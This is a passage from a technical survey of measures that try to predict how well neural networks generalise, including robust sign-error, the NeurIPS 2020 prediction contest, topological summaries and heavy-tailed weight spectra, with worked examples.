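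Rules of thumb also predict the gap. Practitioners expect it to shrink with more depth, width, dropout and weight decay, a higher learning rate and a smaller batch, and they have a customary ranking of optimisers. Jiang and colleagues score each rule on its own hyperparameter, and the scores range from 0.97 for dropout to −0.06 for the optimiser. The average is 0.59, higher than the Ψ of any measure, but a second table reverses the sign for batch size, which would lower the average to 0.40. The rules draw on years of labelled tests of similar networks, but someone who knows how two networks were trained can often use them to tell which generalises better without computing anything from the weights.

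The results for sharpness held up when Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and when they used SVHN. But when they stopped training earlier, at a cross-entropy of 0.1, the Ψ of magnitude-aware sharpness fell to 0.26, below the path norm's 0.35.

### Worst cases instead of averages

Ψ averages thousands of small comparisons. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that an average is the wrong way to judge a theory. If a theory claims to explain why networks generalise but always gives the wrong answer for one kind of change, that counts against it, however many other changes it gets right.

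They trained 10,000 networks of a similar design on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ten random seeds for each of 1,000 settings, and tested 24 measures. Their unit of comparison, which they call an environment, is a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3 with everything else equal. Ten seeds on each side give 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order:

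sign-error = ½ × average of [1 − sgn(*G*′ − *G*) · sgn(*C*′ − *C*)],

where *G* and *G*′ are the gaps of the two networks and *C* and *C*′ their values on the measure. A measure that is always right in 90 environments and always wrong in 10 has an average sign-error of 0.1. Its robust sign-error, the maximum over environments, is 1.

Chance differences could also produce failures, so Dziugaite and colleagues dropped pairs whose gaps were too similar for the test set to distinguish. With 10,000 test images, their rule excludes differences below about two percentage points. They gave more weight to clearer differences and discarded environments with too few usable pairs. For width, only 328 of 4,000 environments remained, because widening these already large networks hardly changed their gap. Much of what Jiang and colleagues scored under width may therefore have been noise.

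All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each measure ordered every usable pair wrongly in at least one environment.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the gap, but some measures built from the product of the layers' weight sizes grew with the training set in shallow, narrow networks. The effect of depth was harder to predict. A flatness measure from the PAC-Bayes family did well when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5, and almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth varied. Jiang and colleagues had found a ψ of 0.93 for the path norm when they varied depth. The two experiments used different ranges of depth, and most of the earlier networks used dropout while the later ones did not, so differences of this size in the set-up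 seem to be enough to determine whether a measure works.

Judging a measure by its maximum error over thousands of environments is severe if the aim is only a useful forecast, because one bad environment counts as much as a thousand. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile, and by that standard some measures did well on SVHN. They also fitted a line to predict the size of the generalisation gap from each measure, chosen to minimise the worst error over all settings. Many measures beat a constant guess, with the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures among the best. The measures therefore contain information about generalisation, but a good average doesn't identify the settings where they fail.

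### Changing the optimiser

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, look for such failures by changing the training procedure in ways that hardly affect the network's accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. Under Adam, another optimiser, with the same learning rate, it was near 10⁻¹ and no longer changed in a consistent direction. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm again started high, between 10⁵ and 10⁶, and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error was nearly the same under all three procedures.

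Anyone ranking these networks by path norm would conclude that Adam with the higher learning rate generalises far better than SGD. Jiang and colleagues had already found a sign of weakness in the path norm, a ψ of 0.15 across optimisers, but ψ is a rank correlation and cannot show that the values differ by a factor of a million. The path norm also kept rising under Adam after the network had classified every training image correctly, while under SGD it slowly declined.

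One possible reason is that many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that if a network's outputs do not depend on this scale, training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay gives exactly the same outputs at every step as training with a fixed rate, but with ever larger weights. Training choices that look ordinary can therefore distort measures of weight size by rescaling the weights without changing the outputs. Jiang and colleagues guarded against this by merging the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before measuring.

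The PAC-Bayes measure was much steadier when the optimiser changed, but it hardly varied with the difficulty of the dataset. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with the same hyperparameters on MNIST (handwritten digits, which are easy to classify), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 (photographs, which are hard). The test errors were clearly different, yet the measure had nearly the same value for all three. It could still rank networks trained on one dataset, but a low value would be no reason to expect a low error.

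Optimisers affect which solution a network finds, so a good measure should arguably respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree when the network's predictions change, but they object to measures that change a lot while the predictions and the test error stay almost the same. Stability is not enough to make a measure good, just as invariance to rescaling is not, because the number of weights is among the most stable measures in their scoring.

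### A bound that does not look at the trained weights

Zhang and Louis get better results from a different PAC-Bayes bound, which uses the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. The lower this probability, the higher the bound. This probability depends on the functions that an architecture tends to compute, so it doesn't change with the size of the trained weights or with which of many equivalent settings training found.

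This explains why the bound follows the difficulty of the data. Random networks of a given architecture compute some functions far more often than others. If simple functions of the image separate the classes, a comparatively large share of random networks will fit the labels. If someone replaces part of the labels with random ones, only a much more irregular function will fit them, and the share collapses. In the experiments, the bound rose smoothly with the amount of label corruption. It also put MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order and stayed fairly close to the actual error as the training set grew. (For technical reasons, Zhang and Louis merged the classes of each dataset into two for this test.)

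However, the bound has the same value for every network with the same architecture and training set. It therefore cannot distinguish a good learning rate from a poor one, and it would be useless for choosing among the many networks of Jiang and colleagues that differ only in how they were trained. Zhang and Louis compute it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates extremely wide networks but leaves out feature learning, in which a network adapts its representations to the task. The bound also applies to a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may differ from the network someone uses. It predicts how hard a dataset is for an architecture, so it is hardly an intrinsic evaluation of a particular network.

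### Corrupted and perturbed images

All these tests used clean images, but Nakai and colleagues asked whether the measures still work when the test images are degraded. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a network with three convolutional layers, a 32-layer ResNet, and a Network-in-Network like those in the earlier experiments. They computed every measure from the clean training data and tested the networks on clean images, on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of gradually perturbed images.

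Sharpness measures tended to correlate with the gap on both clean and degraded images. Several other measures correlated weakly or negatively with the clean gap but positively with the gap on degraded images, so testing only on clean images would have ruled them out. Some of these results depended on the architecture. Calibration measures, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, had an average Ψ of 0.36 on corrupted images for Network-in-Network, but only 0.04 for the simple network and 0.09 for the ResNet.

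For Network-in-Network on corrupted images, many measures had an average sign-error close to one half or worse when only the learning rate differed, and a much lower one when only the weight decay differed. In the experiment of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, sharpness did well when the learning rate varied, with a ψ of 0.76. Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data instead of stopping at a fixed loss, so the stopping rule, as well as the corrupted images, could explain the difference. The poor results matter because the learning rate is one of the settings that developers tune most often.

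Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose a network from each of 26 candidate sets. Each set contained networks of one architecture from one series of training runs, and was paired with one kind of degraded image. The aim was to pick the network with the smallest gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on those images. They scored each choice by normalised regret, which is 0 for the smallest gap in the set and 1 for the largest.

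| Selection by | Mean normalised regret | 95% interval | Pick among the best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 | 58% |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 | 65% |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 | 62% |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 | 58% |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138 to 0.283 | 42% |
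| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 | 20% |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 | 23% |

The magnitude-aware measure in this table is based on the distance between the trained and initial weights, so it is related to the measure that did best in the earlier comparison. The input-gradient norm measures how strongly the network's loss responds to small changes in the pixels, so it is a natural measure to try on noisy images. Clean validation accuracy is source accuracy, measured on the fifth of the training images that Nakai and colleagues set aside.

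Sharpness and the input-gradient norm were clearly better than random choice, but their lead over source accuracy is uncertain. The intervals overlap widely, and magnitude-aware sharpness and source accuracy each picked a network from the best 20% in 15 of the 26 sets. The overlap does not prove that two methods are equally good, because both chose from the same sets and a set-by-set comparison could be more precise. But the sets also share architectures and training runs, which the intervals do not account for, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the table suggests. The measures may be slightly better than source accuracy, but 26 sets are too few to establish this. They have the practical advantage of needing no held-out images.

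The ranking also depends on a filter. Nakai and colleagues kept only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, a threshold they say they had not fixed in advance. Training cross-entropy is also one of the selectors being compared, and the filter leaves little variation in it. They repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with none. Several findings held at the other thresholds, but some comparisons between families of measures changed without the filter, and they call the ranking exploratory.

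Yet the filter unintentionally helps by nearly ruling out networks whose gap is small only because they are inaccurate on all images. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy for that image is at least log 2, or 0.69. A network with an average cross-entropy of 0.01 can therefore misclassify at most 1.4% of the training images. Among the networks that passed the filter, the gap should lie within about 1.4 points of the error on the degraded images, so a small gap is nearly equivalent to high accuracy on those images. Nakai and colleagues do not claim that their measures select for accuracy, and leave that test to future work.

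## Two attempts in 2020 to predict test error without a test set

Most tests of complexity measures checked only whether a measure could rank networks. In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (2020), Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues went further and tried to calculate a network's test performance in percentage points. Later that year, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS invited anyone to submit a measure and scored it on networks the entrants had never seen. Both attempts produced measures that worked well on some networks and poorly on others.

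### Cycles in a graph of units

Corneanu and colleagues feed the training images through a network and record how strongly each unit responds. In a convolutional layer, they count the average output of one filter as a unit. They compute the correlation between every pair of units across the images and draw a graph that joins strongly correlated units, whether or not the network connects them. They describe the graph's shape with persistent homology, which tracks holes in the graph as the correlation threshold for joining two units is lowered.

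A graph of four units shows how this works. The distance between two units here is one minus the absolute value of their correlation, as in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022).

| Pair of units | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C and D | 0.6 | 0.4 |
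| D and A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B and D | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The method raises a threshold from 0 and joins each pair of units once the threshold reaches the distance between them. At 0.5, the link between D and A closes a ring with a hole. At 0.7, the link between A and C splits the ring into two triangles. The method treats any three units that are all joined to each other as a solid triangle, so the hole disappears. This cycle has a birth of 0.5 and a death of 0.7. Its life is the difference, 0.2, and its midlife is the halfway point, 0.6.

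A real network has many cycles, and Corneanu and colleagues average the lives and midlives over all of them. In their experiments, networks with a longer average life tended to have a smaller generalisation gap (a correlation of −0.76), and networks with a higher average midlife tended to have a larger one (0.82). The last step is a linear formula:

estimated gap = *c*₁ × life + *c*₂ × midlife + *c*₃.

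If the coefficients were −30, 40 and 5, a life of 0.2 and a midlife of 0.6 would give a gap of −6 + 24 + 5 = 23 points. A network with 99% training accuracy would then have an estimated test accuracy of 76%.

### Errors of the topological estimate

Corneanu, Escalera and Martinez fit the coefficients to other networks whose gaps they already know, so the fitting algorithm in the version they published at the computer-vision conference CVPR takes a test dataset as an input. They also used test performance to decide when to lower the learning rate during training.

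To check the estimates, Corneanu and colleagues left out one result at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and used it to predict the one left out.

| Problem | Data | Networks | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, 200 classes of ImageNet | AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18, three small convolutional networks | 8.45 |
| Recognising facial movements | BP4D, DISFA, EmotionNet | VGG16, ResNet-18 | 5.52 |
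| Assigning each pixel to a class | Pascal VOC, Cityscapes | Fully convolutional versions of VGG16 and ResNet-18 | 4.60 |

They conclude that this is as accurate as computing the error with a labelled test set. That is true only of a tiny test set. If a classifier's true accuracy is 60%, testing it on about 20 random labelled images also gives an average error of some 8.5 points. (The other two problems use different scores, so the comparison applies only to objects.)

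The estimates were worse for unfamiliar data. When Corneanu and colleagues left out a whole object dataset, the average error ranged from 4.8 to 22.5 points, depending on the dataset and the network. An estimate that is off by 22 points is about as accurate as one based on three labelled images. For facial movements, the range was only 3.1 to 7.5 points. Corneanu and colleagues also did not compare their results with the error from always guessing the average gap, which is an important baseline.

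### The rules of the contest

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set a harder test of whether a measure carries over. The organisers included researchers from both of the large experiments on complexity measures. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The program had no access to test data or the internet and had to process a network in about five minutes on average.

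The contest used 550 image classifiers in eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 because the organisers never released Task 3. Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2 and see their scores on Tasks 4 and 5 during the contest. Tasks 6 to 9 stayed hidden and determined the winner. Nearly all the networks again had a training accuracy above 99%, so their generalisation gap nearly equalled their test error.

The scoring was designed to give no credit to a measure that merely detects depth. Take all the networks that share two hyperparameters, such as depth and learning rate, and compare them in pairs. For each pair, note whether the measure rises or falls from one network to the other, and whether the gap does. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the gap's direction that knowing the measure's direction removes. If the two directions agree in a proportion *p* of pairs, and rises and falls are equally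 common, this share is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This share is 1 if the measure is always right and 0 if it is right half the time. If the measure is right for 80% of pairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.6), the share is 0.28. The organisers repeated the calculation with different sets of hyperparameters held fixed, kept the lowest result for each task, and averaged these results over tasks to get the score. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

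The formula gives the same value for a *p* of 0.2 as for 0.8, so a measure that is usually wrong scores as well as one that is usually right. Someone choosing a network therefore cannot tell from a high score whether higher values of the measure predict better or worse generalisation.

### The winning entry

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, won by multiplying two numbers. One is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how well a layer's representations separate the classes. For each class *i*, let *S*ᵢ be the typical distance of its points from their centre, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the centres of classes *i* and *j*. The index is the average over classes of

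max over *j* ≠ *i* of (*S*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ)/*M*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose that a layer has a single activation and represents two cats at 1 and 3 and two dogs at 7 and 9. The centres are 2 and 8, each point is 1 from its centre, and the index is (1 + 1)/6 = 0.33. If another network puts the cats at 0 and 4 and the dogs at 6 and 10, the centres are the same but the index is (2 + 2)/6 = 0.67. Both networks separate these animals perfectly, but the second leaves less room for an unusual cat. Because the index is a ratio, multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 does not change it. (Rescaling single units still can.)

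On the CIFAR-10 networks of Task 1, the index scored 25.22 when Natekar and Sharma computed it on the third layer from the end, but only 1.76 on the first. They nevertheless considered the first layer most suitable for comparing networks with different architectures.

The second factor is the share of blended images that the network misclassifies. Natekar and Sharma make each blend by averaging two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, so a blend of two cats should be classified as a cat. If a network has memorised a dog that someone mislabelled as a cat, it will probably misclassify blends of that dog with real cats. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.033 for a network with an index of 0.33 that misclassifies 10% of blends, and 0.20 for one with an index of 0.67 that misclassifies 30%. This half of the winning measure uses only the network's outputs and amounts to a labelled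 test on artificial images.

Natekar and Sharma also entered two measures based on margins inside the network. Both estimate how far a representation would have to move before the network changed its answer, by dividing the difference between two class outputs by how fast that difference changes. If the output is 7 for cat and 4 for dog, and the difference shrinks by 1.5 for each unit of movement, the distance is 3/1.5 = 2. This distance is then divided by the spread of the layer's representations and averaged over many images. The measures use blended images, or images augmented with changes such as flips, zooms and altered contrast, because most of the networks classify the original training images comfortably.

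| Task | Images | Networks | Test accuracy (%) | Index × blends | Augmented margin | Blended margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67–86 | 0.00 | 5.73 | 1.11 |
| 2 | SVHN | 54 | 70–95 | 32.05 | 44.60 | 47.33 |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | 96 | 54–68 | 31.79 | 47.22 | 43.22 |
| 5 | CINIC-10 | 64 | 25–67 | 15.92 | 22.82 | 34.57 |
| 6 (hidden) | Flowers | 96 | 58–74 | 43.99 | 8.67 | 11.46 |
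| 7 (hidden) | Pets | 48 | 45–52 | 12.59 | 11.97 | 21.98 |
| 8 (hidden) | FashionMNIST | 64 | 90–94 | 9.24 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| 9 (hidden) | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 84–93 | 25.86 | 15.25 | 20.78 |

The winning measure averaged 22.92 on the hidden tasks, about what a measure would score if it consistently ordered 77% of pairs correctly. It scored 0.00 on Task 1 but 25.86 on Task 9, though both use CIFAR-10. The two tasks use different architectures, and the networks in Task 9 were trained on randomly flipped and cropped images.

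Even training accuracy did better on Task 1. In the contest forum thread *explain the baseline behavior*, charlesmartin14 (2020) reported that it scored 8.1, although it barely varied between networks. An organiser replied that training accuracy had predicted poorly on the private networks.

The two margin measures had the best averages on the four tasks open to entrants, 30.09 and 31.56, but fell to 9.29 and 13.93 on the hidden tasks. The published rules allowed one final submission, but each team got three, according to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024). Natekar and Sharma used theirs for three different measures. If they had submitted only the measure with the best average on the open tasks, they would have scored 13.93.

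The same thesis gives a drop of 41% for the winner and 76% for the runner-up, which measured robustness to augmented images. The winner's figure seems to compare two different measures, since 22.92 is 41% below 38.9, the average of the blended margin on Tasks 4 and 5. The winning measure itself scored slightly higher on the hidden tasks than on the open ones. Still, measures chosen for their results on some networks often failed on others. The organisers' explanation was that a given way of altering images suits only some datasets, and that some networks had already trained on altered images.

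### A correlation that reverses

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that a measure's correlation with test accuracy can reverse when networks are grouped by depth, a problem that affects more than this contest. They grouped the networks of Tasks 1 and 2 in this way. One of their measures is based on the spectral norm, the most that a layer can stretch its input, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. Theoretical bounds suggest that networks with a lower norm should generalise better, and across all the networks in Task 2 they did. Within three of the four depth groups, however, a higher norm went with higher test accuracy (tau between 0.36 and 0.60), and in the fourth there was hardly any relation (0.01). The correlation for another measure, an exponent describing the shape of each layer's spectrum, also reversed within groups, but from positive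 to negative.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. An invented example with six networks is enough to show it.

| Network | Measure | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow 1 | 7 | 80 |
| Shallow 2 | 8 | 82 |
| Shallow 3 | 9 | 84 |
| Deep 1 | 2 | 90 |
| Deep 2 | 3 | 92 |
| Deep 3 | 4 | 94 |

Within both the shallow and the deep group, accuracy rises by two points for each unit of the measure, so the correlation in each is 1. But the deep networks have lower values of the measure and higher accuracy than the shallow ones, so the Pearson correlation over all six networks is −0.81. Kendall's tau is −0.2, because the measure ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy in the six pairs within groups and in the opposite order in the nine pairs across groups.

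Both correlations are correct, but they apply to different choices. Someone choosing among the three deep networks should take the one with the highest value. Following the pooled trend would mean taking Deep 1, the worst of the three. The pooled trend does help someone choose between a shallow and a deep network, but they could also do that by counting layers.

The pooled correlation also rests on less evidence than it seems to. The example has six networks, but the negative sign comes from a single contrast, between shallow and deep. Similarly, the 54 networks of Task 2 have only three depths. A pooled correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the correlation within each group and the number of groups. The groups should separate networks by anything that could affect both the measure and accuracy, such as depth, architecture or training data.

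The same concern applies to Corneanu and colleagues' estimates, with datasets as the groups. Harder datasets tend to produce larger gaps, and they may also change how units correlate. The formula's estimates could then partly reflect which dataset a network was trained on, which would help explain the large errors on some datasets left out of the fit.

Holding hyperparameters fixed, as the contest did, reduces the problem without removing it. In the forum thread, charlesmartin14 also reported that sharpness scored only 0.5 on Task 1, although its rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across six groups. The contest fixed at most two hyperparameters at a time, so the others could still obscure a relation that was clear within narrower groups. The organiser who replied called the score "extremely harsh".

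### Later attempts

After the contest, the organisers released all the networks, and researchers used them to develop new measures. *Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) describes measures of how accuracy changes when training images are blended to different degrees, and some versions clearly beat the winning measure on four tasks. The best measure from this line of work averaged 24.18 on the formerly hidden tasks, according to the 2024 thesis, only slightly more than the winner's 22.92. Another team used generative networks to make an artificial test set and averaged 50.93 on the open tasks, but two of the hidden tasks had too few images for this method. The method also tests only a network's outputs, not its internals. According to the thesis, the later researchers do not appear to have kept the hidden tasks separate while developing their measures, so their scores may be too high.

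Ballester and colleagues, who included three of the researchers behind the original topological estimate, tried to make it work for larger networks. The original method's computing time typically grows faster than the cube of the number of units, so their version samples 3,000 units at a time and averages over 20 samples. They fitted a linear formula to half the networks in a contest task and used it to predict the gaps of the other half. They did the same for the contest's leading entries. The table gives *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average gap.

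| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topological summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Contest winner | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Contest runner-up | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The topological summaries did better than a constant guess on both tasks, which the 2020 experiments had not established. But these are only the two public tasks, and the contest's runner-up, which did very well on them, averaged only 10.16 in the contest's score on the hidden ones. Ballester and colleagues also found that their summaries clustered the networks by depth, so some of the predictive power probably comes from depth. They still saw a consistent trend among networks with the same number of convolutional layers.

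*Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (2021) uses persistent homology to compare a network's topology before and after successive weight updates, without using any data. A related approach computes a fractal dimension from the path that the weights take during training. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) found that differences in hyperparameters confounded the correlation between this dimension and the generalisation gap, and that the dimension failed to predict generalisation for networks trained from poor starting weights.

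## Scoring a model from its weights alone

Most of the measures in the 2019 and 2020 experiments need the training data, but someone who downloads a language model often gets only the weights. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who found the reversed correlations in the 2020 contest, had already developed a method that scores a model from its weights alone. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) applied it to hundreds of published models with WeightWatcher, a free program that computes the scores.

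### From a weight matrix to an exponent

The weights between two layers form a matrix **W**. Multiplying its transpose by **W** gives a square matrix, **W**ᵀ**W**, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches its input along different directions. Before training, the weights are random and the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, falling within a band with sharp edges. After training, their distribution usually has a long tail of large values.

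The method fits a power law to this tail. Between a lower limit λ_min and the largest eigenvalue λ_max, it takes the density of eigenvalues to be proportional to λ^(−α). If α is 2, the density falls to a quarter each time the eigenvalue doubles, and if α is 4, it falls to a sixteenth. A small α therefore means a heavy tail. With *k* eigenvalues above λ_min, a standard estimate is

α = 1 + *k* / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

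Here are two invented layers with eight eigenvalues each.

| | Eigenvalues | α from the top four | α from the top six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2, 4, 7, 10, 12, 15, 20, 40 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Layer 2 | 10, 20, 60, 100, 110, 115, 150, 200 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

For the top four eigenvalues of layer 1, λ_min is 10 and the ratios to λ_min are 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.67, so α is 1 + 4/2.67 = 2.5.

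To score a whole network, Martin and Mahoney multiply each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and average over the layers. This average, called weighted alpha, should be lower for better models. With base-10 logarithms and the top four eigenvalues, layer 1 contributes 2.5 × 1.6 = 4.0 and layer 2 contributes 4.0 × 2.3 = 9.2, so the network scores their average, 6.6.

The last column of the table shows how much the comparison between layers depends on the fitting range. Layer 1 has the heavier tail when four eigenvalues are fitted, but layer 2 does when six are. WeightWatcher tries different lower limits and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the eigenvalues and the fitted curve. But Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization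 metrics* that fitting a smaller part of the tail can also reduce this distance. Other researchers always fit the top half of the eigenvalues, so values of α from different papers are not directly comparable. The estimate of α is also less precise for light tails. Martin and colleagues consider it very good when α is between 2 and 4, but they report layers with values of 8 and 12.

### What a heavy tail might mean

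Martin and Mahoney call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, and "self" means that ordinary training does this without an added penalty. According to the theory, training builds up correlations among the weights, which produce the heavy tail. The idea comes from statistical physics, where power laws often appear in systems with correlations at many scales. In an image classifier, the scales might be groups of nearby pixels and groups of distant ones. On this view, a layer with a small α has captured patterns at many scales, which should help the network generalise.

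This is more an analogy than a derivation. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the notion of scale is less clear for images and text than for physical systems, and that several mechanisms could produce the tails. The case for α therefore depended on its correlation with accuracy.

### Published models, 2020 and 2022

Martin and colleagues compared the reported test accuracies of published image classifiers with four scores computed from the classifiers' weights. The table shows Kendall's tau between accuracy and three of these scores. A perfect result is −1, which means that the more accurate of any two models always has the lower score.

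| Series | Models | Sum of squared weights (log) | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The correlations are high, but α contributes little to them. In three of the four series, the largest eigenvalue alone ranks the models just as well. The models within a series also differ mainly in depth. For example, the five ResNets have from 18 to 152 layers and their accuracy rises with depth, so counting layers also ranks them perfectly.

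The comparison across many architectures is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Martin and colleagues examined over 400 models, but their summary includes only 108. They left out architectures with fewer than five models and those for which the scores did not correlate positively with test error, so readers cannot tell from the summary how often the method fails.

Weighted alpha can rank language models in the wrong order. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better data. Weighted alpha is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, which wrongly favours GPT. Many layers of GPT have unusually small largest eigenvalues, and these lower its score. The plain average of α orders the two models correctly. Among the larger versions of GPT2, however, the plain average hardly changes (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 from medium to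 largest), while weighted alpha falls from 9.74 to 7.17, as it should. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend weighted alpha for comparing well-trained models and plain α for detecting poorly trained ones, but someone who has only the weights may not know which case applies.

Yang and colleagues, who included Martin and Mahoney, then ran a controlled test of 28 measures. They trained 360 translation models on German and English sentence pairs, varying the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth, and judged the translations by BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation. Measures of the shape of the spectrum, such as α, tended to follow BLEU, while measures of the size of the weights followed the generalisation gap and often ranked the models in the opposite order to BLEU. A small gap can go with poor translations because language models usually do not fit their training data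 perfectly.

The good results for shape depended on sensible training settings. When Yang and colleagues added models trained with very high learning rates, the overall trend reversed, even though the trends within groups were in the right direction. They advise against letting poorly trained models influence the analysis. That advice is reasonable for testing a theory about good models, but it limits the method's use on a model of unknown quality.

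Yang and colleagues also tried the measures on 51 published language models from eight families, including BERT and GPT2. They counted a larger or deeper model as better than others in the same family. Measures of shape again did better than measures of size, but no measure had a particularly strong rank correlation with model quality. On a grid of 24 small BERT models, one of their shape measures correctly scored wider models as better but wrongly scored shallower ones as better too.

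### An explanation from the final layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, look for a statistical reason behind these correlations. They divide a network into its features, which are the activations entering the final layer, and the weights **W** of that layer. Then they ask how probable the training targets would be if one kept the features and drew **W** from a Gaussian distribution. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy. It is low when the features suit the task so well that many settings of **W** would fit the targets.

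Computing this quantity normally requires the training data. To avoid that, Wilson and colleagues assume that the final layer fits the training targets exactly and does so with the smallest possible weights. **W** then contains all the necessary information about how the features relate to the targets. For a network with *m* outputs, the free energy becomes

λ/(2*m*) · Tr(**W**ᵀ**W**) − 1/(2*m*) · log det(**W**ᵀ**W**) + ½ log(2π/λ),

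apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data. Tr is the sum of the eigenvalues, det is their product, and λ (here not an eigenvalue) sets how small the random weights tend to be. With the λ that minimises the expression, it simplifies to a constant plus

½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

If a final layer has eigenvalues 5 and 5, their arithmetic and geometric means are both 5, and the ratio is 1, the lowest possible value. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 8, the means are 5 and 4, and the ratio is 1.25. The formula therefore gives equal eigenvalues the best score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier tails are better.

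Wilson and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the eigenvalues follow a particular family of distributions with parameters κ and β. Raising κ or lowering β makes the tail heavier. They prove that, when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, each κ has one best ratio κ/β, and a heavier tail past that ratio makes the free energy worse. At the best ratio, increasing κ always improves the free energy, but β must then increase too, and the distribution approaches the Marchenko–Pastur shape of a random matrix. The theory therefore supports an optimal tail heaviness rather than the simpler rule that a smaller α is better.

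The derivation makes strong assumptions. It is for regression with squared error, but the models are classifiers and language models. It also assumes an exact fit to the training data, which large language models do not achieve. Large language models also have more possible output tokens than features, so they need a second version of the formula, which strictly applies only to models of equal width. The derivation covers only the final layer, though Wilson and colleagues often find similar correlations deeper in the network.

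They tested the free energy on image classifiers trained on ImageNet and compared it with the older scores. The table gives Spearman correlations with test accuracy, where −1 is again the ideal.

| Models | Weighted alpha | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, older weights | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| ResNet, current weights | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| DenseNet, older weights | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| DenseNet, current weights | −0.40 | −0.80 |
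| VGG, older weights | −0.98 | 0.81 |
| All current models without dropout, except vision transformers | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Models with dropout before the final layer | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The first two rows show that weighted alpha ordered the ResNets perfectly when Martin and colleagues tested it, but hardly at all once new weights replaced the old ones. Its correlation was −0.87 across the three older series and is 0.53 across the current models, but these two pools contain different architectures, so the ResNets are the fairer comparison. Wilson and colleagues suggest that years of fine-tuning the training procedure may have over-regularised the current weights.

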